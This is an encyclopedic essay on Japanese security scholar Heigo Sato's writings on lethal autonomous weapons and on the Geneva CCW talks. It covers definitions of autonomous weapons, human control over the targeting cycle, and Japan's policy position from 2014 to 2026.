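# Heigo Sato on lethal autonomous weapons and Japan's policy

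## Heigo Sato and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Heigo Sato (佐藤丙午) is a Japanese scholar of international security and a professor at Takushoku University in Tokyo. He studies arms control, defence industries and strategic trade controls, among other subjects, and through this work he has taken part in the international debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014. In at least three years he has joined Japanese officials at the Geneva talks, where governments are trying to agree on rules for such weapons. He writes and lectures mostly in Japanese. He treats military AI largely as an "enabler" that makes existing weapons faster and more accurate.

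Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, but most descriptions are close to the one in a working paper by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which refers to systems that can find and engage targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator".

LAWS were only a prospect for most of the time that diplomats have discussed them. The political scientist Daisuke Akimoto wrote in *International Regulation of "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (LAWS)* (2019) that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, but that is now out of date. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which AI software guided the drones and the operators had no control over them. The software was targeting fuel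 canisters near a petrol station. One drone went off course and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of LAWS against civilians, though civilians were not the intended target.

### What the law of war asks of any weapon

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. It prohibits the use of weapons that by nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or that are inherently indiscriminate. States at the Geneva talks restated this prohibition for LAWS in 2019, according to Digital Watch's overview of the negotiations, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In each attack, commanders must also distinguish civilians from combatants, hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions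 to limit that harm.

Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state to review in advance whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The legal scholar Seigo Iwamoto, who followed a year of the talks in *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations* (2023), found that all sides valued these reviews. Critics objected that each state reviews its own weapons, and Argentina pointed out that countries that import weapons often lack the means to assess them.

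The Zaporizhzhia strike is a useful test of how these rules apply. A drone that misses and kills bystanders is not by itself proof of a crime. American delegates argued much the same in June 2022, at an informal online meeting between that year's two Geneva sessions, saying that accidental civilian deaths can be tragic without necessarily breaching the law. Moffett instead objects to the decision to treat every fuel canister as a target, which he thinks likely amounts to a war crime. A canister may belong to an army or to a motorist. If the software cannot tell which, and no operator can step in, people can only make the judgement that the law requires before launch.

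### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983. The main treaty is a framework, and its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions. *特定通常兵器使用禁止制限条約（ＣＣＷ）* (2025), a short guide to the convention by Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (軍縮会議日本政府代表部), describes several of them. Protocol III forbids attacks on civilians with napalm and other incendiary weapons, and Protocol IV forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments that want binding rules on LAWS can therefore propose another protocol without having to create a new treaty.

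It is less clear how far such a protocol could go. Iwamoto argues that the CCW belongs to humanitarian law, which limits how armies use weapons, and that bans on developing or possessing a weapon belong to the separate law of disarmament. In his view, this contradiction has been present in the talks since 2013. States that wanted to abolish anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so outside the CCW, in treaties of 1997 and 2008. Campaigners often cite these two precedents, though the distinction is not quite as clear as Iwamoto suggests, since the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers covers transfer as well as use.

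CCW members took up LAWS in 2013 and held a first informal meeting of experts on 13–16 May 2014. It was the first multilateral meeting on such weapons, according to *Report on Activities* (2014) by Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Two more informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016, also to discuss the subject and report back. In 2016 the members replaced them with a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met on 13–17 November 2017, when the convention had 125 parties (UN Geneva, *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to Meet*, 2017).

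The GGE's name is a little misleading. The group is open to every CCW member, as well as to non-members, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. Most participants are diplomats, officers and ministry lawyers, with a few academics. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Its mandate for 2024 and 2025 was to draft elements of an "instrument". The members left open whether this would be a treaty or something weaker.

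The group works by consensus, so a text passes without a vote if no delegation formally objects. Iwamoto insists that consensus differs from unanimity and from a veto because it presupposes that every side will compromise. He accuses Russia of abusing the rule in 2022 by treating it as a veto. At the March session, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia complained that sanctions had kept its experts from travelling, and the dispute took up two of the five days. At Russia's insistence, the other three days were informal and were not webcast. In July, the chair's draft report contained six substantive paragraphs, on matters such as which weapons to prohibit and how to keep humans in control. The report that the group adopted included none of them.

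Consensus thus differs from a veto largely because states act in good faith, and the procedure offers little remedy when they do not. The consensus rule did once work against Russia, when its delegates tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft. The chair ruled that the organisations could speak, treated the Russian objection as a challenge to the ruling, and found no consensus to overturn it.

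Impatience with the consensus rule has pushed part of the debate to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Japanese delegation's *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025), a summary of the talks, records that the Assembly voted in December 2023 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on LAWS. The report, published in August 2024, renewed his call for a binding instrument by 2026. *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (October 2026), an article in the Korean news weekly 한겨레21, reported that the UN draft on LAWS had lost wording on human control and on protection after three years of discussion.

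### From the defence institute to Takushoku

Sato came to this subject from defence studies. He was born in Okayama Prefecture and received a doctorate in political science from Hitotsubashi University in 1999, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's short profile, *Heigo Sato*. He then worked at the National Institute for Defense Studies, the defence ministry's research institute, becoming a senior fellow. He moved to Takushoku in 2006 and has been a professor there since 2014, according to the foundation.

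At Takushoku, he belongs to both the Faculty of International Studies and the Institute of World Studies (海外事情研究所), the university's centre for research on international affairs. He was the institute's deputy head by June 2018, and his Nippon.com author profile, *Satō Heigo*, still listed him in that post in March 2024. His byline on a July 2026 article about whether the defence industry can drive economic growth (Sato (2026), in *防衛産業による経済成長策に関わる課題*) lists him only as a professor at both the institute and the faculty.

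His funded research reflects the same interests. From 2017 to 2019, the GGE's first three years, he led a publicly funded project on how innovation in science and technology affects international security, according to the National Institute of Informatics' national researcher database (NII's *Sato Heigo*). He has since joined a Nagasaki University project on emerging technologies and strategic stability, which runs from 2024 to 2026, and he leads a new project, for 2026 to 2028, on how the physical infrastructure behind data turns into geoeconomic power.

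Export control is Sato's other recurring subject. He has spoken at least twice to the Japan Association of International Security and Trade, a learned society for that field. In September 2015 he spoke about unmanned technology, and in 2019 about Japan's decision to remove South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations.

### Sato at the Geneva meetings

Sato attended the first informal meeting, in May 2014, as a member of Japan's delegation and an expert on arms control and disarmament. The other members were Ambassador Toshio Sano and officials from the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, and economy, trade and industry. Akimoto reports this, citing the delegation itself. *Clash of Killer Robots?*, an article in the current affairs magazine The Diplomat, gives the same account in almost the same words, so the two are hardly independent sources.

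Sato was due to give one of four opening talks in the session that Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014) lists as "Operational and military aspects". The other three speakers were a scholar from the United States Naval Academy, a French lieutenant colonel and a retired German colonel. Sato's topic was the military implications of LAWS and possible ways to manage their risks. The title of his talk does not show his position on a ban, but the topic is one a strategist would address.

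According to The Diplomat, Sato also attended the GGE's April 2018 meeting, again with the Japanese ambassador and officials from the foreign and defence ministries. By then states were openly divided, mainly over whether to negotiate new law on fully autonomous weapons. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to do so at that session, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Two months later Sato was an invited speaker at a public session of Japan's main AI conference, together with Kentaro Minami, the foreign ministry official who handled the LAWS talks. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (人工知能学会), in *AIに関わる安全保障技術をめぐる世界の潮流* (2018), described the event as a way for its members to learn where the world debate on AI and security was heading.

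The strongest evidence is for 2019. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for that year's GGE includes Sato under Japan and identifies him as a professor at Takushoku University. He is the only one of the twenty people listed under Japan who is from a university, and nearly all the others are diplomats, defence ministry staff or officers of the Self-Defense Forces. The list covers the March and August sessions together, so it doesn't show whether he attended one or both.

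On 19 September 2019, a month after the August session, Sato was one of three presenters at a public debriefing on Takushoku's campus about the GGE and a conference of the Arms Trade Treaty. The Arms and Civil Society Research Forum, which brings researchers and activists together, lists him as co-representative in its announcement, *Joint Debriefing Session on the CCW-LAWS GGE and the ATT-CSP5* (2019). The commentator came from the Network Against Japan Arms Trade, and Sato's research grant helped support the event.

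In a single year, Sato belonged to a government delegation and helped to lead a forum where opponents of arms exports spoke. Neither role makes him a spokesman. Governments bring academics to such meetings for their expertise, so his place on the delegation is not evidence that he agreed with its instructions or wrote them. Japan's official position is the government's, and not necessarily Sato's. It includes strong support for holding these talks in the CCW, which Japan (2025) repeats in a working paper.

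### His writings on LAWS

Sato's publications on autonomous weapons are few and mostly short. These are the main ones, with English versions of the titles.

| Year | Work | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 無人化技術 (Unmanned technology) | Lecture outline for the security and trade association |
| 2019 | 人工知能の安全保障上の可能性と情報の管理について (On the security potential of artificial intelligence and the management of information) | Article in *CISTEC Journal*, an export control periodical |
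| 2019 | 「キラー・ロボット」をめぐる技術革新と倫理 (Technological innovation and ethics around "killer robots") | Six-page article in the magazine *Gaiko* (Diplomacy) |
| 2025 | 自律型致死兵器システム (Lethal autonomous weapons systems) | Co-written chapter in an introductory book on disarmament |

The *Gaiko* article is open access, according to NII, and the 2015 outline is free to read in full. The 2025 chapter is in a 432-page printed book from the Japan Association of Disarmament Studies. Sato wrote the chapter with two colleagues, so it is hard to attribute any one sentence in it to him. One of the colleagues, Kousuke Saito of Sophia University, has written separately on the state of the LAWS debate (Saitou, in *自律型致死兵器システム(LAWS)をめぐる議論の現在地*).

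Most of what is known about his views on LAWS comes from three lecture outlines of one or two pages each and a learned society's summary, in its own words, of a fourth talk. These documents are good evidence of what Sato thought worth raising but weaker evidence of what he concluded, because a speaker may put an argument on a handout in order to reject it. The outline of September 2015 (Sato (2015), in *無人化技術*) includes the line "methods of regulation" with nothing underneath it. The first item under a later heading, on export control, is "arms race or non-proliferation", and the outline doesn't show which he expected.

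## What counts as an autonomous weapon and where humans must decide

In March 2014, two months before the first Geneva meeting, Sato spoke to the Japan Association of International Security and Trade about the spread of "unmanned automatic weapons" (無人自動兵器). An unmanned weapon has nobody on board, but a remote pilot may still fly it and decide on every shot. An automatic weapon carries out at least part of its task without a new command. Sato's outline lists this difference as a topic but does not explain it. He translates the Japanese term into English as "Unmanned Autonomous Weapons", so the terms were still used loosely. As an example of the weapons' spread, he cites the SGR-A1, a 2006 sentry robot from the South Korean company Samsung Techwin.

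Sato also contrasts real weapons with Skynet, the computer system in *The Terminator*. He asks whether armies should leave the decision to attack to a "system" on board the front-line weapon, and "how far" human judgement should reach into the loop of decisions that leads to an attack. The second question treats human judgement as a matter of degree, which is more practical than asking whether machines have taken over. Further down the outline, Sato lists the reliability of the AI, its exposure to bugs and jamming, and who would be legally responsible, but he gives no answers there.

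By September 2015, Sato was separating drones from LAWS. He did so under the heading of the April 2015 CCW meeting, so he may have been recording a distinction delegates made there rather than proposing it himself. The distinction is useful either way. A drone falls within the LAWS debate when software picks its target, as at Zaporizhzhia, but not when a pilot does, however deadly the drone is. The outline also lists abilities that the AI researcher Stuart Russell had identified as relevant, including perception, navigation, motor control and tactical decisions, all of which have many uses outside weapons.

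### AI as an enabler

Sato set out his view most fully in his talk at the AI conference on 5 June 2018. According to a summary by the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2018), he acknowledged the worries about military AI but said that the technology was not producing robot killers like the Terminator. He argued that people should understand AI as an "enabler" that improves the accuracy and speed of existing weapon systems, from logistics to battlefield management.

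Others have reached similar conclusions. One of the GGE's 2019 guiding principles is that states should not anthropomorphise the technology when they draft policy. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen (2024) draws on human factors research to argue that machines have no autonomy as such, only "bounded autonomy", much as people have only bounded rationality.

Sato illustrated the idea with the targeting cycle, NATO's sequence of decisions leading to an attack. Forces find a possible target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack it (the "target" step), engage it and assess the result. Sato added a step, "select", in brackets between "target" and "engage". He said fast computation helps at every step, but each step needs its own technology. Finding, for example, depends on detecting and identifying objects, while assessing requires software that can evaluate the earlier judgement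 and recommend a second strike. Systems that find and fix targets under time pressure were already in use in 2018.

This is the most useful part of the talk because it focuses on which step the AI performs, which is more precise than asking whether a weapon "has AI."

### Three uses for the enabler

Sato named three things that armed forces want from AI, one of which is help with bulk data. His example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use collected images and audio in combat support. It was a sensitive choice, since more than 3,000 Google employees had asked their chief executive that April to pull the company out. Sato considered Maven closer to intelligence work than to military activity. He said that no human staff could process so much data and that, apart from the question of its sources, processing it was no different from ordinary commercial practice.

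That defence is hard to reconcile with his own framework, because finding something in an image is the first step in the targeting cycle towards attacking it. The software may be the same as a retailer's, but here it is used for targeting, which is presumably what the Google employees objected to.

Armed forces also want faster decisions. Sato said that war had entered an age of short, decisive campaigns in which striking first counts for more. This was a poor forecast about whole wars, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine had lasted more than four years by the time of the Zaporizhzhia strike. It is more accurate for single engagements, where seconds matter and which are the relevant cases for human control. Sato doubted whether anyone could guarantee "meaningful human control" at every step when the steps follow each other so quickly. The Japanese phrase in the summary is closer to "meaningful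 human judgement", which requires more than having a person operate the weapon.

The last use is operating complex systems. Ideally, Sato said, a person would steer each machine separately. In practice some unmanned systems work far out of sight, and drones have to communicate with one another without a person in between. The AI researcher Satoshi Kurihara (2025) warns in *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット*, a talk to the same trade and security association, that several machines working together can produce results nobody foresaw, even if programmers have prescribed what each machine does. He compares this to a flash crash on a stock exchange.

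### An Iron Dome interception, step by step

Sato's example of speed was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that protects cities from rockets. Its radars, control centre and launchers stand around a city, and it detects and intercepts attacks automatically. Sato said automation is unavoidable where nobody knows when or how an attack will come.

The table follows the example through the cycle, which Sato did not do, as far as the summary shows.

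| Step | What the system does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Radar picks up a rocket | Nothing at this moment; officers chose the site and settings earlier |
| Fix | Computers work out its position and course | Nothing |
| Track | Computers follow it and predict where it will land | Nothing |
| Target | Computers compare that point with the areas to protect | Commanders chose those areas in advance |
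| Select | Computers assign an interceptor | Commanders may have set priorities in advance |
| Engage | A launcher fires | An operator may approve or stop the shot, if the settings and the time allow |
| Assess | Radar shows whether the rocket is gone | The crew decides whether to change anything before the next attack |

People make nearly all their decisions before the rocket appears or after it has gone. During the attack they make at most one, within seconds. Few people object to this, because the target is a rocket and waiting for a human would lead to deaths in the city. The main risk to bystanders is that the system mistakes an aircraft for a rocket.

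Sato also mentioned defences that respond to an attacker's radio signals by automatically striking the attacker's base. Directly after this he said that nobody had settled whether "this automated defence system" was a LAWS. He may have meant only the systems that strike back, or Iron Dome as well. Both follow the same steps, but a system that strikes back targets a base with people in it, and it may locate the source of the signal wrongly. An error at the "target" step can therefore kill people on the ground.

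Minami, the foreign ministry official who spoke after Sato, said the GGE in Geneva had also not resolved whether rules should cover defensive systems or at which point in the targeting cycle a human had to be involved.

### Which definition applies

Whether Iron Dome counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. Kaneko (2024), in *LAWS(自律型致死兵器)のCCW(特定通常兵器禁止制限条約)における規制に関する結論の可能性について*, an article in a journal of Japan's naval staff college, gives two of the best-known definitions. The American one, from a 2017 paper to the GGE, is close to the usual description of LAWS as weapons that operate without further intervention by a "human operator" after activation. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2018 definition covers weapons with autonomy in their "critical functions", which can select, track and attack targets without human intervention.

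Both have since changed their wording slightly. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023 and replaced "human operator" with "operator". In its 2021 position, the Red Cross describes weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, and adds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. The American wording starts from the moment someone switches the weapon on, while the Red Cross draws attention to what that person cannot know at that moment.

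Neither definition requires AI, so both cover some old weapons. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the example of the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo used from 1943 that homed in on German submarines by sound. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) therefore concentrates on the narrower group of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. The paper argues that these weapons bring new risks, such as unexpected escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings.

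An Iron Dome battery that fires without waiting for approval is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, which includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. But the directive exempts supervised systems from a special senior review if they protect bases or vehicles against sudden attack and do not target people. Kaneko reserves the term "LAWS" for autonomous weapons whose task is to kill or injure people. By that definition, Iron Dome is autonomous but not a LAWS, while a system that automatically strikes an enemy base fits the term much better.

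Other definitions are stricter. Masahiro Kurosaki of Japan's National Defense Academy describes LAWS as weapons that choose targets and decide to attack independently of human will. Read literally, this definition might exclude any weapon that does what its programmers intended. Wyatt points out in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that such differences are one of the main obstacles to a treaty.

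### Control over design and control over operation

Sato took a different approach to human control in an outline from March 2019. Under the heading of LAWS and AI, he wrote that the objects of control are "design" and "operation". The outline doesn't explain why. His word for control is 管理 (*kanri*), which also means management, and he uses it in the same outline for export control. Kaneko uses 制御 (*seigyo*), a more technical word for controlling a machine. Sato's word suits a broad idea of control that begins long before anyone launches a weapon.

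Designers decide what the sensors may treat as a target, what the weapon does when the data are unclear, and whether a crew can stop it. Commanders decide where and when to use it, against whom, and whether anyone monitors it. In 2020 Israel told the GGE that autonomous weapons work as humans have designed and programmed them. Kaneko notes that Israel did not explain why this would make other states' worries groundless. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) also addresses the design stage, in a research and development guideline that calls for "appropriate human involvement" in AI-equipped systems.

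Suppose a missile defence battery has passed every test. A commander moves it next to a busy airport, does not load the new flight routes, and leaves it on automatic with a crew that has never practised stopping it. It shoots down an airliner. The failure lies in how the battery was operated. The designers may have done their job, and a review before purchase would have found nothing wrong with the weapon. Good design could have made the accident less likely, for instance by blocking automatic fire until someone had loaded the routes, but designers cannot foresee every misuse.

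Having a human in the loop doesn't solve the problem if that person approves whatever appears on the screen. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) says the most pressing danger is that commanders will use these systems as an excuse to give up their own responsibility to judge. Japan's defence ministry made human judgement and responsibility the first of five principles in its AI policy of November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026). Filler worries about officers who would sincerely endorse that principle and still approve everything the system proposes.

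Design and operation are also hard to separate in practice. In 2018 Sato asked whether an algorithm could adapt to changed surroundings and still meet an army's requirements. If engineers retrain the software during a war, they are redesigning the weapon while it is in use. Data labelling, another topic in his 2019 outline, raises the same difficulty. Someone who labels pictures of fuel canisters as military targets has made part of a targeting decision, possibly months before the attack and without knowing where it will happen.

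The GGE's principles cover both stages. They state that humans cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and that states should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle. The group's 2021 report gives examples of what control might involve:

- limits on the types of target
- limits on the duration, area and scale of use
- ways for people to intervene or switch the weapon off
- clear procedures that keep operators informed and able to control it

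Kaneko found no state that opposed human control as such. Russia objects to the phrase "meaningful human control", which it considers legally irrelevant and likely to politicise the talks. Argentina, the Philippines and Spain are among the states that insist on control over the critical functions. Australia, Finland, Germany and Russia do not want to prescribe a particular method. Kaneko could not place the United States, Israel, China or Japan clearly in either group. He also notes that governments propose conditions without specifying whether a weapon must meet all of them or only one. Delegations that support "meaningful human control" can therefore mean quite different things by it.

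### When a machine selects a person

The enabler view treats AI as only making weapons faster and more accurate, but opponents of LAWS think a machine that selects a human being to kill differs in kind from older weapons, and many people find this difference decisive. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots maintains that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line", a claim that Foreign Policy's *In Defense of Killer Robots* (2015) quotes and disputes. Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) introduces the issue by contrasting drones, which a human operates remotely, with autonomous weapons, which themselves determine who lives or dies. Greater accuracy does not answer this objection, because a machine could identify enemy soldiers perfectly and still kill them without any person having considered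 whether they, in particular, should die.

Supporters of the enabler view can reply that a person does decide, by setting the criteria and launching the weapon, and that artillery crews also kill people they never see. Minami reported that states disagreed even about the easier case, where a human makes the final decision, and whether that is enough to show that the robot has no power over life and death.

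The reply is weakest where several enablers work together. Software that only helps to find or track a target leaves the other decisions to people. But if there is such an aid at every step, people may have no decision left to make during the attack, even though no single component looked like an autonomous weapon. The contrast with the Terminator makes this easy to miss. Kurihara's typology includes an intermediate kind that he calls the "Roomba type", after the robot vacuum cleaner. It follows its program, fires by itself, and cannot cope with situations it was not programmed for. It can kill people without having any intentions. The drones over Zaporizhzhia seem closer to this type than to either an aid or a Terminator.

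Neither Sato's outlines nor the summary of his 2018 talk directly answers the moral objection, though his *Gaiko* article on the ethics of "killer robots" may. The closest the talk comes is a military argument that war is a means to a political end and armies will not accept weapons that may stray from that end. The summary presents this as a point that "has also been made", so Sato may have been passing on someone else's view.

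This argument gives good reason to expect armies to want control, because an officer has little use for a weapon that might attack an ally or widen a war the government wants to contain. But the argument is about the aims of whoever is fighting, not the safety of the people the weapon could harm. If a government wants certain people dead, a machine that reliably selects and kills them serves its political purpose.

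Competition may also make the armies less cautious. Kurihara expects them to eventually let AI decide when to fire, because an opponent that already does so will react faster than a human can. He also argues that strict limits make a weapon less adaptable, and that the more adaptable side has the advantage. People would then give only very general orders. The AI would choose whom to kill, though an army could still refuse a weapon that ignored its orders.

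## The choice between a ban and existing law, and Japan's position

The two main options for governments that do not want to rely on the caution of armies are to negotiate a new treaty banning some autonomous weapons, or to keep the existing law of war and try to apply it better. Sato noted in his September 2015 outline that some participants had spoken openly against a ban at the CCW's informal meeting that April, but he did not name them. His next line mentions "the perspective of each country's security policy" and, in brackets, "the problem of the technology gap".

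He does not explain the gap, but it would matter because a ban would take an advantage away from countries that can build autonomous weapons, while those that cannot would give up little and gain some protection. The gap could also have the opposite effect if a weaker army hopes that cheap autonomous weapons will help it catch up. Sato also asks what states want unmanned weapons for. He separates the "macro" view from the "micro" view of a single fight. His example of the macro view is the Third Offset Strategy, an American plan to counter rivals through superior technology.

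The same outline records broad opposition to turning AI into weapons, which Sato attributes to "fear of its future potential". Two months earlier, AI and robotics researchers had published an open letter on the subject, which he says drew worldwide media attention because Stephen Hawking had signed it. Sato does not dismiss this fear, since he also lists the possibility of indiscriminate mass killing and asks how reliable the technical safeguards would be.

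Sato's March 2019 outline addresses the legal setting of the talks. One heading reads "issues in debating within the framework of humanitarian law", and the line below it has only two terms, "disarmament" and "humanitarian". The Japanese word for "issues", 課題 (*kadai*), can mean either difficulties or tasks. Sato may have meant that the two aims conflict, but he does not say so or give reasons.

Iwamoto's distinction between limiting how armies use a weapon and abolishing the weapon offers one way to fill the gap. An autonomous weapon that always complied with the law of war would satisfy a humanitarian lawyer, but a disarmament negotiator would still worry about who had it, how many they had, and whether rivals would rush to build their own.

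At the 2018 AI conference, Minami recalled that the first official international debate on LAWS took place in the UN Human Rights Council. He said the talks ended up in the CCW partly because of concern that the Council would put human rights first and neglect security (Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2018).

### The argument for a treaty

Mary Wareham argued in a 2019 Human Rights Watch statement that "international law was written for humans, not machines." The organisation wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, which it considered equivalent to banning weapons that lack such control. The treaty would combine prohibitions with positive obligations so that it also covered how armies use weapons that remain legal.

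At the August 2019 session, Russia called it "premature" to discuss the dangers of LAWS before anyone had produced them. Human Rights Watch replied that prevention would be much harder once the weapons existed. Since the Zaporizhzhia strike, Russia can no longer argue that the weapons are hypothetical, and it is reported to have used them.

The UN Secretary-General called for a binding instrument by 2026, a deadline that states are about to miss. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans both autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, and restricts all others. Supporters can point to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons. But a protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the laser protocol, according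 to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November conference.

### The argument for existing law

The United States made the opposing case in a working paper dated 4 November 2026. It favoured a non-binding text, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice change. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Kurosaki mentions a different objection, that it is too early to regulate these weapons because states do not share an understanding of what they are.

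The objection about definitions has lost some of its force, because the GGE agreed on a working description in September 2026. The American argument for flexibility is stronger, since a treaty written in 2015 around the robots of that time might fit today's drone software badly. But a government can abandon a non-binding text as easily as it can update it, and the text protects civilians most when an army obeys it under pressure.

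The harder issue is whether existing law already requires a human to be involved. If it does, a new text mainly has to explain how; if not, states that want that requirement have to create it. In its own papers, Japan's government prefers existing law but admits that the law does not explicitly mention human involvement.

### Japan's position from 2014 to 2024

Japan's position has changed little since the talks began. Human Rights Watch observed in 2019 that Japan often said it had "no plans" to acquire fully autonomous weapons and stressed meaningful human control, but did not support negotiating a treaty. Japan had not joined the 29 countries then calling for a ban. Wareham criticised Japan for taking a "back-seat role" and pointed out that it had supported the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Members of the Diet, Japan's national parliament, have discussed LAWS since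 2015, according to Akimoto.

Minami gave the government's view at the 2018 conference. Japan did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement, and it thought the CCW was the right place for the talks. It also did not want careless regulation to hold back advanced technology for civilian use. Minami conceded that if consensus failed, willing states might one day write a separate treaty outside the CCW. The conference summary also covers Sato's talk but does not record whether Sato agreed with Minami.

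From 2022 Japan worked on proposals with the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and South Korea, and later Poland. In March 2023 all of them except Poland submitted "draft articles" to the GGE, listing prohibitions and other measures based on humanitarian law. Japan also accepted discussion of the subject in the UN General Assembly. According to the Japanese delegation's summary, Japan and the other G7 countries voted for the December 2023 resolution asking for the Secretary-General's report. The resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among the opponents and China and Israel among the 11 abstentions.

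### The working paper of May 2024

The resolution also invited governments to send in their views. Japan (2024) submitted an eight-page working paper dated 24 May, its fullest official statement on LAWS. The paper divides autonomous weapons into those that states should not permit and those they should restrict.

Japan puts two kinds of weapon in the first group. One is any weapon that nobody could use lawfully, for instance because it is inherently indiscriminate. The other is a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement", with no appropriate level of human judgement and no responsible chain of command. For all other autonomous weapons, Japan wants limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms could help to enforce these limits.

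The first kind is already illegal. For the second, Japan accepts that human involvement "is not a concept explicitly stated" in humanitarian law, but derives the requirement from the law's purpose. A weapon without human involvement may not do what its users intended, and it may be hard to identify the commander or operator responsible for the result. Because only humans can be held accountable, humans have to be involved.

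Yet on the outcome of the talks, Japan says in the paper that what is needed is "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It suggests codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier demand that states not permit a whole class of weapons. A political declaration can discourage a government from building such a weapon, but a government that disagrees with Japan's reading of the law would not violate any treaty by building one.

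Japan argues that rules are effective only if they are universal, so states with advanced technology have to take part, and consensus is the way to keep them involved. This is a serious argument for a country whose neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea, because a strict treaty that none of them signed would bind Japan but not them. But relying on consensus gives the most reluctant states, such as Russia, great influence over how demanding the rules are.

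Japan's promise not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons also leaves room for interpretation. Japan says that, "at least in the present moment", such weapons cannot necessarily be relied on to comply with the law. That reason could disappear as the technology improves, although the argument about accountability would remain. The promise also depends on what counts as human involvement. The paper prefers "appropriate" human judgement, the adjective in the Pentagon's directive, and says that what is "meaningful" may vary with the weapon and the situation. An Iron Dome battery on automatic might well count as having enough human involvement, because commanders choose its settings and the area it protects.

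Japan has practical reasons to keep that room. According to the paper, autonomous functions under human control reduce human error and save labour. Kaneko quotes the government's policy promise to take an active part in making rules on LAWS, and its plan to strengthen defence with both unmanned and crewed systems.

Japan wants the talks to address weapon systems rather than technologies such as autonomy in general, because rules on a technology could discourage civilian research. It also wants to keep LAWS separate from the wider debate on responsible military AI, which covers tools that help commanders make decisions.

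### The Defense AI Vision of November 2026

The defence ministry restated the promise in its *Defense AI Vision* of November 2026, which builds on a basic policy from July 2024. According to 日本時事新聞, the document says Japan has declared that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Its first principle is human judgement and responsibility, and it also requires AI to comply with international and domestic law from research to operation.

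The policy describes human supervision of AI more specifically than the 2024 paper does. It calls for people to move from merely checking the AI's output to setting its purpose and the limits of its authority, supervising it according to the use and the risk, and stepping in when necessary. Staff would receive training against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. The ministry would test systems before introducing them, monitor and reassess them in use, and return to an earlier version if an update went wrong.

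This is a sensible response to officers approving whatever appears on the screen, but it also means that a person need not approve every action. That hardly matters for a system that sorts satellite images, but if a system can attack, it matters a great deal whether "supervise" means watching each engagement or reading a report afterwards. The policy leaves this question to a later implementation plan, which is supposed to show where people will supervise and intervene in particular missions.

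### Where Sato and the government meet

Sato and the Japanese government share a practical view of military AI. He calls it an enabler of existing weapons, and the government expects it to reduce errors and save labour. Both treat human involvement as a matter of degree. Sato also divides control into design and operation, which resembles the government's insistence that humans be responsible throughout a weapon's life cycle. The GGE had also adopted that idea of responsibility. These similarities do not show that Sato or the government influenced the other.

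Sato's analysis makes the official position harder to defend. The government assumes that appropriate judgement and a responsible chain of command will remain possible. If his 2018 doubts about human control in a fast targeting cycle are justified, officials have to say which steps need a person. The 2024 paper does not specify these steps and, judging by the press report, neither does the 2026 policy.

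Separating LAWS from decision-support tools makes sense for diplomats, who would never finish if they had to regulate all military software. But separate talks on weapons and on decision-support tools could each miss the case where several of Sato's enablers together leave a person with little to decide.

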